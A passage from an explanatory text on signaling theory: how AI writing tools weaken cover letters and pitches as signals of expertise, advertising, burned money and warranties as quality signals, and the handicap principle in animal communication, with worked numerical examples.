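| Helps experts more | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Helps experts much more | 1 | 0.33 |

If AI improves every pitch by the same amount, the receiver can judge expertise as accurately as before, however large the improvement, because experts stay just as far ahead of novices. The receiver just expects more of everyone. Accuracy falls when the boost varies for reasons unrelated to expertise, because the receiver can't tell a good writer from a good user of AI. It falls most when AI improves novices' pitches just enough to match those of experts.

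AI can also make pitches more informative, but only if the extra help it gives experts over novices outweighs the noise it adds. With these variances, the covariance must exceed about 0.62. In principle, AI could help novices so much more than experts that receivers could identify experts by their weak pitches, but Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely.

A signal therefore fails when it costs every type the same, which may or may not happen when the average cost falls. This fits the schooling model, where multiplying everyone's costs by the same factor left employers just as well informed. Workers in that model could always respond to lower costs by getting more education. A freelancer has less room to respond by tailoring more, since a proposal that already answers every point in a short job posting can hardly be tailored further.

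### Experts and novices with ChatGPT

Cowgill and colleagues estimated the covariance in 2023 experiments, for which they recruited 343 people to write pitches and 801 to judge them. In the hiring half, writers with experience in either data science or management consulting each applied for jobs in both fields. In the other half, entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education each pitched start-ups in both. Each person thus wrote as an expert in one field and as a novice in the other, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to rewrite. The evaluators knew which pitches came from the ChatGPT round and estimated the chance that each writer had worked in the field.

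ChatGPT raised evaluators' ratings of the pitches by 4 to 6% and made the ratings more alike. On a standard readability formula, the writing went from a high-school senior's level to a college senior's. Some of this improvement may have come from rewriting, since every ChatGPT version was a second draft. Evaluators put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT, when the truth was about 50%, but they were worse with it at telling which writers were experts.

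The researchers estimate that AI reduced evaluators' accuracy by 4 to 9%. The lower figure is based on how unsure the evaluators were, and the higher one on the logarithm of their squared errors. The squared error itself rose from 0.30 to 0.31, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Evaluators were not good at the task to begin with. Across all the pitches, they rated 36% of the real experts and 32% of the novices as more than 60% likely to be experts.

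The estimated covariance for the whole group was slightly negative, at −0.012, and only marginally significant, but it had opposite signs for two groups of writers. For writers from English-speaking countries it was −0.034, and evaluators' errors rose by about 18% on the logarithmic measure. For writers from other countries it was +0.056, and errors fell by about 16%.

Cowgill and colleagues had expected such a difference. A retail expert with imperfect English still knows the trade's English terms and can use them to direct ChatGPT and catch its mistakes, which a novice with the same English can't do. In keeping with this, experts from non-English-speaking countries changed their pitches more than novices did when they could use ChatGPT.

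The finding is encouraging but tentative. Evaluators were not clearly more unsure about one group than the other. ChatGPT also improved the pitches from non-English-speaking countries less than the others, although under the model a higher covariance should go with a larger improvement.

### Callbacks and interviews

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at the months around the launch of Freelancer.com's writing tool, using 5 million cover letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Tailoring was measured by how much the words in a letter overlapped with those in the job posting. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and offers by 79%.

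Yet freelancers used the tool for only 17% of the letters written after its launch. Some must have used other AI programs, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch. But employers couldn't see who had used AI, so they had reason to discount every well-tailored letter, including those people had written themselves.

Cui and colleagues also found that the tool helped weak writers more than strong ones, with the best writers improving their tailoring by 27% less than the worst. Using it raised a freelancer's chance of a callback by about 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%, though this estimate is imprecise. Early users benefited from employers' trust in tailored letters, but the advantage faded after two months, even though the letters stayed just as well tailored. Employers may have been learning to recognize AI-written letters, or to expect tailoring from everyone.

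Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Signals*, found no such advantage in a field experiment at two Dutch universities. They had 137 students write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the two groups. ChatGPT improved the average letter by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained more, but recruiters were no more inclined to invite its users to an interview.

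The recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. ChatGPT improved standard parts of the letter, such as the introduction and conclusion, but not the explanation of why the applicant wanted the job, even though students repeatedly asked it for help with that part. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39% but used longer words, so the letters seemed no clearer. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, and later models may explain an applicant's motives more convincingly.

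All three studies found that AI helped weaker senders more on average. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, this kind of covariance does the most damage. Their results differ on whether letters become more alike. In the experiments, where everyone in the treated group could use ChatGPT, it narrowed the differences between letters. On Freelancer.com, where only some people used AI, Galdin and Silbert found that the differences grew. Employers lost information in both situations, so similarity between letters can't be the whole problem.

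### What employers used instead

Employers on Freelancer.com came to rely more on reputation. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to a freelancer as a $27.96 lower bid before ChatGPT, and a $46.24 lower bid by 2024. Cui and colleagues found a smaller shift in the first months after the tool appeared. A freelancer's rank, which depends on past reviews, predicted callbacks about 5% more strongly but did not predict offers any better.

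A good record is harder to fake than a letter, because a freelancer has to complete jobs to get one. But it was a poor substitute for the lost signal, since reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability in Galdin and Silbert's model. Relying on past work also hurts newcomers, even able ones. More than 70% of the freelancers in the pre-ChatGPT data had never won a job on the platform.

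Other evaluators wanted evidence that costs more to collect. When writers could use ChatGPT, evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments said they would pay 6 to 9% more, or a little over $2 per pitch, for a background check on an applicant or market research on a start-up. In a follow-up survey about hiring, they most often preferred an interview as the alternative.

Effort still has some value. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing the AI's draft. Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 other recruiters judge some of the students' letters. When told which letters came from students with ChatGPT, the recruiters gave better evaluations to high-quality letters written without it. Without this information, recruiters identified AI-assisted letters no better than chance, so an applicant who works unaided benefits only if someone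 can vouch that they did.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire people for short trials and judge them by their work, which removes the need for a signal before hiring. But each trial takes time and money, so an employer with 60 applicants would find it hard to offer trials to more than a few.

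## When do burned money, advertising and warranties reveal quality?

Buyers expect a company to praise its new product whether or not it is any good, so the praise alone tells them little. In the 1970s, the economist Phillip Nelson argued that advertising could still be informative, even when it contains no facts, because companies often hope to sell to the same people again. His argument applies mainly to experience goods, such as restaurant meals, which people can judge only by using them. Shoppers can inspect a sofa before they pay, and LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information* notes that sellers have no informational advantage about features that buyers can inspect.

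### A campaign that only a good product can repay

Suppose an advertising campaign persuades 1,000 people to try a product, and nobody buys it without one. The seller earns 5 on each sale. In a second period, 80% of them buy it again if it is good, but only 10% if it is bad. The good seller earns 9,000 over the two periods and the bad seller 5,500, so a campaign that costs between 5,500 and 9,000 is profitable only for the good seller.

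| Seller | Profit per sale | First period | Second period | Most it would pay for the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good product | 5 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Bad product, equally costly to make | 5 | 5,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Bad product, cheaper to make | 8 | 8,000 | 800 | 8,800 |
| Bad product, much cheaper to make | 9 | 9,000 | 900 | 9,900 |

The campaign would cost both sellers the same, so it separates them by differential benefit, as Rayco's tedious form did: the honest seller gains more from it. The honest seller has to spend enough to deter the liar, at least 5,500 here. Buyers need to see that the campaign was expensive, but its content doesn't matter. Linnemer (2008) compares such advertising to "burning money in public".

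The last two rows of the table show a weakness that Richard Schmalensee pointed out in 1978. Bad products are often cheaper to make, so a bad seller may earn more from each first-time buyer. If the bad seller makes a profit of 8 per sale, only a campaign costing between 8,800 and 9,000 is worthwhile for the good seller but not for the bad one. If the profit is 9, the bad seller can outspend the good one, so no campaign can reveal quality.

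In 1984, Richard Kihlstrom and Michael Riordan analyzed when advertising can signal quality in markets where firms take prices as given. If good firms that don't advertise eventually earn a good reputation anyway, advertising only brings forward their sales at the higher price. It can then signal quality only if making a good product raises a firm's fixed costs and not its cost per unit. If good firms that don't advertise never earn a reputation, advertising can signal quality even when bad products are somewhat cheaper to make.

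### Signaling through price instead

A seller can also sacrifice money by charging less. Suppose the good seller in the example cuts its introductory price by 6, losing 1 on each first sale, and returns to the normal price in the second period. With 1,000 buyers it ends up with 3,000, while a bad seller that copied it would lose 500. A campaign costing 6,000 would leave them with the same amounts, but the lower price should also attract more buyers. The good seller gains 3 from each extra buyer, because it loses 1 on the first sale and expects 4 from repeat business, while the bad seller loses 0.5. The price cut is therefore the better signal, and buyers get the money that the campaign would have wasted.

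*Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1984) models a seller that chooses both its introductory price and its spending on uninformative advertising. When a good product costs no more to make than a bad one, the good seller's cheapest way to distinguish itself is to set a low price and spend nothing on such advertising, as in the example.

When the good product costs more to make, a high price may work better because it drives some buyers away, and a seller with high unit costs loses less profit on each lost sale. But the good seller also loses more repeat business with each of those buyers. If these effects offset each other, changing the price further hurts both types of seller equally, and the good seller may do best to combine an unusual price with wasteful advertising. In this model, a seller burns money only when good quality is expensive to produce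 and price alone is not the cheapest signal.

These results assume that buyers can judge a product after trying it. Horstmann and MacDonald (1994), in *When Is Advertising a Signal of Product Quality?*, assume instead that a good product sometimes disappoints and a bad one sometimes satisfies. In their model, neither price nor advertising reveals the quality of a new product. Advertising can reveal something about an established product's quality, but buyers remain partly unsure.

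### The option to burn money

A player in a game may want to signal what they are about to do instead of what type they are. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) shows that being able to destroy money can be enough for this, even if the player never destroys any.

Suppose Ann and Carl must choose between two cafés without talking to each other. Both want to meet, but each has a favorite café. Before they choose, Ann can burn 2 units of her own payoff while Carl watches. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Carl's.

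| Where they go | Ann burns nothing | Ann burns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both to Ann's café | 5, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both to Carl's café | 1, 5 | −1, 5 |
| To different cafés | 0, 0 | −2, 0 |

Without the option to burn money, meeting at either café is an equilibrium. With it, only one outcome survives the following reasoning, which game theorists call forward induction:

1. If Ann burned 2 and went to Carl's café, she would get −1 at best. She would get at least 0 by going there without burning anything, so she never does this.
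2. If Carl sees her burn 2, he therefore expects her at her own café. He goes there too, because 1 is better than 0.
3. Ann can thus be sure of getting 3 if she burns the money.
4. If she doesn't burn it, she must be hoping for more than 3. Carl's café could give her at most 1, so Carl concludes that she is going to her own.
5. He joins her there, and Ann gets 5 without having burned anything.

Being able to burn one particular sum does not always ensure that they meet at the better café. Suppose both get 90 if they meet at one café, 72 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. Ann can secure an average of 40 by picking a café at random with the right odds. Burning 40 and going to the worse café would give her at most 32, so burning 40 shows that she is going to the better one and guarantees her 50. But she might still burn nothing and go to the worse café, hoping for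 72, which is more than 50.

If she can burn any multiple of 10, the same argument applies to successively smaller sums. Burning 30 and going to the worse café would give her at most 42, which is less than the 50 she can be sure of. So if she burns 30, Carl can infer that she will go to the better café, which guarantees her 60. In the same way, burning 20 guarantees her 70 and burning 10 guarantees her 80. If she burns nothing, Carl can now rule out the worse café, because 72 is less than 80. Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that the player who can burn money gets her favorite outcome in this way whenever that outcome is unique and a strict equilibrium, provided the available sums are close enough together.

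Their main objection is that Carl may have money to burn too. If he can burn some after seeing what Ann did, the same reasoning gives him his favorite outcome, so whoever can burn last has the advantage. Even when both players want the same outcome, burning money at the same time need not lead them to it. A signal about a type, such as Sally's ability, doesn't have this weakness, because Rayco can't change her ability by burning money, whereas Carl can try to change Ann's plans that way.

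The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein raised the more basic doubt that people may not see burning money as relevant to the game at all. This seems most damaging to the fourth step, because while Carl might make sense of Ann doing something as odd as burning money, he also has to find a meaning in her not doing it.

### Burning money as well as talking

When abilities ran evenly from 0 to 100 and Sally wanted Rayco's estimate to be 10 points too high, words alone let her say credibly only whether her ability was under or over 30. In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) studied such a setting in which the sender can also burn money. Burning a given sum costs every type the same, but it can still separate them because abler types want higher estimates and so gain more from raising Rayco's estimate further.

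Suppose Sally's loss is the square of the gap between Rayco's estimate of her ability and the estimate she wants, and Rayco expects her to burn 20 for each point of ability. If she is honest, the gap is 10, so she loses 100 in addition to what she burns. Burning another 20 to seem one point abler would reduce the loss from the gap to 81, a gain of only 19. Larger exaggerations would leave her even worse off, so Rayco learns her exact ability.

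Sally's total loss for this precision averages 1,100 across all abilities, compared with 933 if she conveyed nothing and 408 if she used the two honest messages. Rayco would prefer her to burn the money, but she would rather use the messages. Karamychev and Visser (2011), in *An Optimal Signaling Equilibrium*, find that a sender who can choose among all the equilibria often burns no money and uses the most informative cheap talk instead.

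Senders can also combine cheap talk with burned money. Austen-Smith and Banks claimed that for any cheap-talk equilibrium, there is another with the same number of costless messages, plus a group at the top who reveal their exact types by burning money. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in their proof. They had overlooked that changing which types send each message also changes how the receiver responds to it. Their claim holds under a standard regularity condition, but without that condition Kartik could prove only that the group at the top can replace the highest costless message.

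In Kartik's version, Sally says "under 30" and burns nothing if her ability is below 30. At an ability of 30, she burns 525, which makes her indifferent between revealing her ability and saying "under 30". She burns another 20 for each point above 30. Burned money can still reveal every type after this correction.

Kartik also proved that as the maximum amount a sender can burn shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach those of cheap talk alone. Under the same regularity condition, a strong rule about how receivers interpret unexpected signals selects the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium in that limit. This gives some reason to discount babbling, although Kartik advises caution because the rule is strong.

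### Paying only when the product fails

A warranty lets a good seller avoid most of the expense of an advertising campaign. Suppose a seller promises to pay 100 if a product fails, and 5% of good products and 40% of bad ones fail. The promise costs a good seller an average of 5 per sale and a bad seller 40. If buyers will pay 20 more for a product with a warranty, only the good seller gains by offering one. The good seller's 5 isn't wasted, because it goes to buyers whose products have failed.

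Grossman argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) that because sellers of good products gain by offering warranties, buyers can assume that sellers who don't offer them have the lowest-quality products. Similar reasoning applies to facts that a seller could disclose and buyers could check.

A bad seller's warranty is expensive only if buyers can collect on it. The table shows how the example changes when buyers don't always collect, or when the warranty makes them careless.

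| Situation | Good seller's cost | Bad seller's cost | Who offers a warranty for a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer with a failed product claims | 5 | 40 | Good seller only |
| Only a quarter of them claim | 1.25 | 10 | Both |
| Bad seller has a 75% chance of disappearing first | 5 | 10 | Both |
| Careless use raises failure rates to 25% and 50% | 25 | 50 | Neither |

Golding points out in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* that earlier models assumed every buyer with a valid claim would make it. When many don't, a warranty costs both the good and the bad seller less, so the bad seller may start to offer one.

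A seller who expects to disappear has even less to fear from making a promise, and the prospect of losing repeat business doesn't deter such a seller either. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assume that buyers know who each firm is, because buyers can't punish a bad firm by shopping elsewhere if they can't identify it. A seller could solve the problem by depositing the 100 with a third party in advance, and software agents might do the same.

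Careless buyers cause the opposite problem, since they can make a warranty too expensive even for a good seller. The seller could then cover only part of the loss. A payment of 60 instead of 100 would cost the good seller 15 and the bad one 30, so if buyers still paid 20 more, only the good seller would gain by offering it. But buyers would have to read the terms, and *A reexamination of the "lemons" market* cites evidence that they rarely read and compare warranties before they buy.

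### Do buyers trust a product more because its seller advertises?

Nelson's idea is hard to test with ordinary sales figures, because an advertisement also tells people that a product exists. Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, got around this with an experiment on Zomato, a restaurant search platform. In August and September 2014, they randomly assigned about 200,000 users of its Android app in 13 Asian cities to one of three groups. One group saw only ordinary search results. Another also saw listings for restaurants that advertised on Zomato's website, with nothing to distinguish them from the other results. The last group saw the same listings in the same positions, but labeled as ads.

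The label increased calls to the advertised restaurants by 77%. For the average advertiser, this was about the same increase as it would get from moving up two deciles in number of ratings on the platform. Restaurants with fewer ratings gained more from the label. Users searching away from their usual city were especially likely to open the page of a restaurant with the label. Both patterns fit signaling, since an ad should matter most to people who know little about a restaurant.

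Restaurants that advertised also got higher ratings over the next two years than those that didn't, so users seem to have been right to take advertising as a good sign. Sahni and Nair observed calls, not meals or spending. They think the experiment may understate the signal, because the label also showed users that the platform's algorithm had not picked the restaurant for them. In Nelson's argument, the signal is credible because a bad restaurant would lose money by advertising, but the experiment did not test whether that was true.

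Moshary's *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, however, studied an e-commerce platform that hid all sponsored listings from 3% of its visitors, and found that the listings reduced the total number of transactions. The experiment changed which products people saw, so it doesn't show how they interpreted the ads, but any reassurance the ads gave was too weak to keep them from reducing transactions.

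Comparisons across brands give Nelson less support. Caves and Greene (1996), in *Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays*, used *Consumer Reports* ratings for nearly 200 kinds of product and found that better brands generally did not advertise more. The exceptions included innovative products, for which ads may have simply given buyers useful facts. Archibald, Haulman and Moody (1983) found that the link between quality and advertising among 178 brands of running shoes grew stronger after a magazine published its ratings, whereas a signal of hidden quality should matter more before buyers can look the quality up. But as Sahni and Nair note, published ratings are a poor measure of what buyers don't know, so these comparisons are a weak test of the theory.

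Laboratory experiments by the marketing researcher Amna Kirmani and others suggest that people infer quality from an expensive campaign, but when the spending seemed excessive, participants suspected that the company was desperate. The simple model does not predict this suspicion, because in it spending more never makes a seller less credible.

### Do better products have longer warranties?

Buyers seem to value warranties. In a survey of the used-car market, the economist James Lacko found that a warranty added 10% to a car's price, though some of that must have been for the coverage itself.

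It is less clear whether warranties indicate reliability. Joshua Wiener in 1985 and Kelly in 1988 compared warranty terms with *Consumer Reports* reliability ratings for several classes of consumer goods, and both found a relationship. Two similar studies by Bryant and Gerner and one by George Priest, published between 1978 and 1981, did not support the idea that warranties are accurate signals.

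Sometimes the less reliable product has the longer warranty. *Warranty Signalling and Reputation* (Balachander, 2001) shows that signaling could cause this when a new company competes with an established one. Buyers already know how reliable the established product is, so its maker has little need to signal it. The newcomer may need a long warranty to show that its product is more reliable than buyers fear, even if it is less reliable than its rival's. A shopper who chose the longest warranty would then get the worse product, even though the warranty correctly signaled that the newcomer's product was not as unreliable as buyers feared.

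## Does the handicap principle explain honest animal signals?

A peacock's train makes him easier for predators to see and catch. Charles Darwin argued that such ornaments can spread even if they shorten lives, because they win mates, but he took the females' preference for granted. In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed that females first preferred an ornament because healthier males had more of it. Once enough females shared the preference, a choosy female's sons would inherit the ornament and attract more mates. That advantage alone could drive the ornament to extremes, even after it had stopped indicating health.

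### Displays as tests

In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) doubted that a misleading ornament could stay attractive for long. Females also judge males by voice, color and movement, so a female who kept trusting a misleading ornament would end up with a worse mate than other females. Zahavi suggested that ornaments are informative because they are dangerous. A male who has survived with a long train has passed a test that a weaker male would probably have failed.

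Zahavi saw the same logic in warblers that leave cover to sing and in birds that dance every day in the same open places. He argued that if these displays served only to show a male's location, they should have become as safe and economical as many alarm calls. He admitted that a female would do better with an equally good male without a train, but assumed that she couldn't identify him. He offered his examples as another way to look at known facts, not as proof.

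The test can work even if males don't adjust their ornaments to their quality. Suppose half of all young males are strong, and strong and weak males are equally likely to grow a train.

| | Strong males that survive | Weak males that survive | Strong males among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a train | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| With a train | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A female who picks a survivor with a train is more likely to get a strong mate. But in 1976 the biologist John Maynard Smith objected that her sons may inherit the train as well as the strength. If they do, 68% of them survive, compared with 78% of the sons of a male without a train. If her daughters inherit only the strength, 84% of them survive instead of 78%. With these numbers, the sons lose more than the daughters gain.

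Penn and Számadó (2019) report in *The Handicap Principle* that three early mathematical models failed to support the idea. In the first, any advantage to choosy females soon disappeared. Maynard Smith's model also failed, even though daughters did not bear the ornament in his version. The third suggested only that handicaps might influence the process Fisher had described. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's reasoning, males should evolve to have one leg and one eye.

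### A different idea, and a stronger claim

Zahavi replied in a 1977 letter that his critics had modeled too simple a kind of ornament. A male might adjust his display to his condition, and a male in good condition might lose less by growing a display of the same size. Weak males would then grow short trains instead of dying with long ones. Zahavi thought that males might lose very little by advertising honestly in this way. He later wrote that a signal is reliable only when a sender would lose more than it could gain by sending a false one. The same condition deterred low-quality senders in the forint game.

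Amotz Zahavi also continued to defend a stronger claim, that waste itself makes signals reliable. In a 1997 book, he and Avishag Zahavi argued that an animal that wastes resources proves it has "enough assets to waste and more". Ordinary natural selection favors efficiency, so he proposed a separate process, "signal selection", that favors waste. He called the handicap idea a principle because he thought it explained communication in general, even between the cells of one body.

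Penn and Számadó object that Zahavi never explained how signal selection works. They also argue that a display that wins a male enough mates to make up for its dangers is an investment, not a waste. They find a similar gap in Thorstein Veblen's 1899 theory that the rich buy luxuries to display their wealth. Veblen did not explain why the rich don't instead buy useful things that others can't afford. The objection seems right, since when a seller signals quality with a low introductory price, the buyers keep the money the seller gives up, so nothing is wasted.

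### Grafen's model

Many biologists accepted the handicap principle after Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) modeled it mathematically. Each male in the model has a quality *q* that females can't see and he can't change. They see his level of advertising, *a*, and infer from it that his quality is *p*. His fitness (roughly, his expected number of offspring) depends on *q*, *a* and *p*. Males "choose" *a* only in the sense that natural selection could have produced a different rule linking advertising to quality.

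Grafen assumed that advertising more reduces a male's fitness if females' opinion of him stays the same, and that a better opinion raises it. He also assumed that better males lose less fitness from a little more advertising, relative to what they gain from seeming slightly better. This is the single-crossing condition from the schooling models. If every male gains equally from seeming better, the condition means that a little more advertising reduces a worse male's fitness more than a better male's.

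Under these assumptions, an honest equilibrium exists. Grafen also proved a converse, which he called the main handicap result. If better males advertise more at equilibrium and males benefit from seeming better, then females judge quality correctly, and advertising itself lowers a male's fitness, with a larger reduction for worse males.

Females would stop responding to a display that misled them. Any male could seem better by displaying more, so if he doesn't, the extra display must harm him at least as much as it would help him. A better male displays more before he reaches that point, so the extra display must harm him less.

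In Grafen's main example, a male survives with probability *q*ᵃ, and his number of mates, if he survives, is proportional to *p*ʳ. A higher *r* means that females are choosier. If *r* is 3, the lowest quality is 0.2 and the minimum display is 1, the equilibrium display is

*A*(*q*) = 1 − 3 ln(ln *q* / ln 0.2).

| Quality | Display | Chance of survival | Mates if he survives, relative to the weakest male |
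|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 9% | 8 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 10% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 21% | 64 |

A male of quality 0.4 could copy the display of a male of quality 0.6 and attract 27 mates instead of 8. But his chance of survival would fall from 8.5% to 1.7%, so on average he would have fewer mates. The best males survive about as often as the worst, even though they display far more. Grafen therefore warned biologists not to expect the males with the largest displays to survive less often.

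The quality of the worst males affects every other male's display, because each male has to outdo those just below him. If the weakest male's quality were 0.02 instead of 0.2, a male of quality 0.8 would raise his display from 6.9 to 9.6. Grafen also addressed part of Maynard Smith's objection with a version in which the display reduces what females gain, because they benefit only from the viability that a male has left after advertising. Displays in this version are still honest but less extreme, and the male of quality 0.8 displays at 4.4.

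Grafen concluded that "persuasive signalling necessarily involves waste, as only costs enforce honesty". By persuasive signaling he meant cases where the sender would like to seem better than it is. He excluded animals with identical interests, such as worker bees whose queen has mated only once. He also accepted that some animals cheat in a stable system, as long as signals are honest on average.

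Zahavi held that the way a signal is costly reveals what it means, so an animal that wastes energy is probably showing that it has plenty. Grafen qualified this view. Bright colors on poisonous prey don't fit it well, because their cost is that they attract predators that don't mind the poison, and that cost isn't necessarily connected to being poisonous. The colors can work as a warning only if poisonous species happen to be the ones that such predators threaten least.

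At the end of the paper, Grafen restated the case for costs in words, arguing that senders can be honest only if "advantageously untruthful" signals would be costly to give. This argument concerns the cost of deception and does not show that honest animals must bear a high cost.

### Honest signals that cost nothing

Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, showed this for two types of sender and two signals. The condition for honesty was again the two-type test, which doesn't require the high-quality sender's cost to be above zero. Hurd imagined a bird that catches insects in flight and flies better with long tail feathers. Strong males could grow them at essentially no cost, while weak males would do better to put the resources into their immune systems.

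Hurd thought that cost-free signals were unlikely when quality and signals vary continuously, as they do in Grafen's model. But Lachmann and colleagues proved that honest signals can be almost free, and their proof covers this case too. Suppose females take every signal at face value, and seeming one unit better is worth 1 to a male. The table shows what different signals would cost a male whose true quality is 4 and, in parentheses, what he would have left after that cost.

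| How the cost rises | Signal 3 | Signal 4 (honest) | Signal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 1.1 (1.9) | 2.0 (2.0) | 3.1 (1.9) |
| Slowly at first, then steeply | 0.0 (3.0) | 0.4 (3.6) | 3.7 (1.3) |
| Not at all up to 4, then by 3 per unit | 0 (3) | 0 (4) | 3 (2) |

In each row the male does best by signaling 4, so females learn the same thing. The honest signal costs him 2 in the first row, 0.4 in the second and nothing in the third.

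The first two rows come from the formula (*q*/*n*) × (*s*/*q*)ⁿ, where *s* is the signal and *n* is 2 or 10. Every male's best signal is his true quality, *q*, at a cost of *q*/*n*. A large enough *n* makes this cost as small as one likes, although the curve never has a corner.

The general proof rests on the difference between the slope of a cost curve and its height. As in the schooling model with many abilities, the slopes of cost and benefit must be equal at the honest signal. Writing *D*(*q*, *s*) for the cost of signal *s* to a male of quality *q*, and *B*(*s*) for its benefit, this means that

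∂*D*/∂*s* = *B*′(*s*) at *s* = *q*.

This condition fixes the slope of the cost curve at a single point. The total cost is the sum of the slopes up to the honest signal, and these can be close to zero until just before that signal.

Grafen's mathematics is consistent with this if "advertising is costly" means that a little more advertising would be costly. The advertising a male already does need not have cost him much. The costs in Grafen's example are substantial because of its formula for survival, *q*ᵃ, which Lachmann and colleagues call a strong and arbitrary constraint. With a more flexible formula, they found an honest equilibrium in which the cost of signaling stayed below 0.01.

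In *Honesty in signalling games*, Számadó and colleagues went further and described all the smooth solutions at once. In their model, an animal signals to ask a receiver for an amount *z* of some resource, such as food. *B*(*z*) is the benefit of getting it, and *T* is what signaling adds to or subtracts from the sender's fitness. If the receiver does best to give the amount *ẑ*, then honesty requires that near this amount

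*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

The second term on the right removes the sender's incentive to ask for slightly more. The third, with *ε* above zero, makes the honest request better than any nearby one. *D*(*q*) is now the effect of signaling on an honest sender's fitness, and it can be negative, zero or positive without affecting whether honesty is stable. The same holds when fitness is a product, such as survival multiplied by mating success.

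An honest signal can therefore benefit its sender even without a response from the receiver. The long outer tail feathers of male barn swallows may be an example. Chisausky and colleagues report that an intermediate length is best for flying, that this best length is greater in better males, and that males' actual feathers are somewhat longer than it. The extra length makes flying harder, but a male might still fly better with the whole feather than with no feather at all.

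This doesn't show that real animals signal for free, because the cost has to rise sharply at the right place for each animal, and the biology may not allow that. Lachmann and colleagues expect the peacock's train to be costly because its cost comes from growing and carrying it. They think sharp increases are more likely where other animals punish those that exaggerate.

### Handicaps or trade-offs?

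Biologists still disagree about what to call the theory that remains. Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen never modeled a handicap. Males in the model display only as much as benefits them, so their displays are efficient. Females' responses make the displays worthwhile despite their costs, and the extra cost of exaggerating keeps males honest. Penn and Számadó therefore think Grafen vindicated Zahavi's 1977 letter and not the handicap principle. *The Handicap Principle* attributes the positive costs in Grafen's results to an added assumption that the worst males incur no cost at equilibrium.

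In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues propose to replace handicaps with trade-offs, in which an animal can do better in one respect only by doing worse in another. In their version of Grafen's model, each male balances survival against reproduction, and he loses fitness if he displays more or less than his optimum. They claim that trade-offs that differ between types of sender are both necessary and sufficient for honesty when interests conflict. In an article from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Zachar says that biologists should ask what an animal would have to give up to fake a signal.

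Looking only at a signal's costs can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that an ornament lowers any male's chance of survival by 0.1 and raises the number of mates he would have from 10 to 12.

| | Expected mates without the ornament | Expected mates with it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong male | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 |
| Weak male | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 |

Both males lose the same amount of survival for the same number of extra mates, but only the strong male gains from the ornament, because survival and mating success multiply. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022) also depends on this assumption. The same result can be described in terms of differential costs, since the weak male gives up a quarter of his chance of survival and the strong male only an eighth, and the prediction doesn't change.

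More practically, the proposal discourages biologists from treating energy use as a measure of fitness. A male that burns more calories to sing may have more offspring as a result. Számadó and colleagues say that confusing the two led to fruitless arguments about how much energy a signal must take to count as a handicap.

Chisausky and colleagues worry that such criticism gives outsiders the impression that costs can't keep signals honest. They call the handicap principle false, but distinguish it from what they call the handicap hypothesis, that if a signal is more costly for low-quality senders, there can be an equilibrium in which senders bear substantial costs and receivers learn their quality. This hypothesis is logically valid and may be true of some species. They regard cost-free and costly honest signals as two ends of a scale, because the cost of exaggerating deters lying in both.

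They also reject the popular generalization that honest senders must get more benefit per unit of cost than liars would. In the following example, the number in parentheses is benefit minus cost.

| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right type | benefit 10, cost 9 (1) | benefit 20, cost 17 (3) |
| Wrong type | benefit 10, cost 2 (8) | benefit 14, cost 8 (6) |

The wrong type gets more benefit relative to cost from either signal than the right type does, yet it does best with the weak signal, while the right type does best with the strong one. Each animal chooses among the signals open to it, so its choice depends on whether the strong signal's added benefit exceeds its added cost. This counts against some earlier statements about efficiency, including one by Számadó in 1999, but not against the newer trade-off theory, which also compares the gains and losses from a small change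 in the signal.

Much of the dispute is therefore about words, since both groups reject a universal handicap principle and agree on what deters liars. They disagree about whether to call a signal a "handicap" when it happens to burden honest senders heavily. Dropping the name seems clearer, since most readers will take it to mean that this burden keeps the signal honest.

Számadó and colleagues think the evidence from animals is enough to reject even the handicap hypothesis, while Chisausky and colleagues think biologists still have to find out how common costly honest signals are. Számadó and colleagues also dispute the assumption, which Grafen shared, that signals must be honest on average to last.

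### Signals that seem impossible to fake

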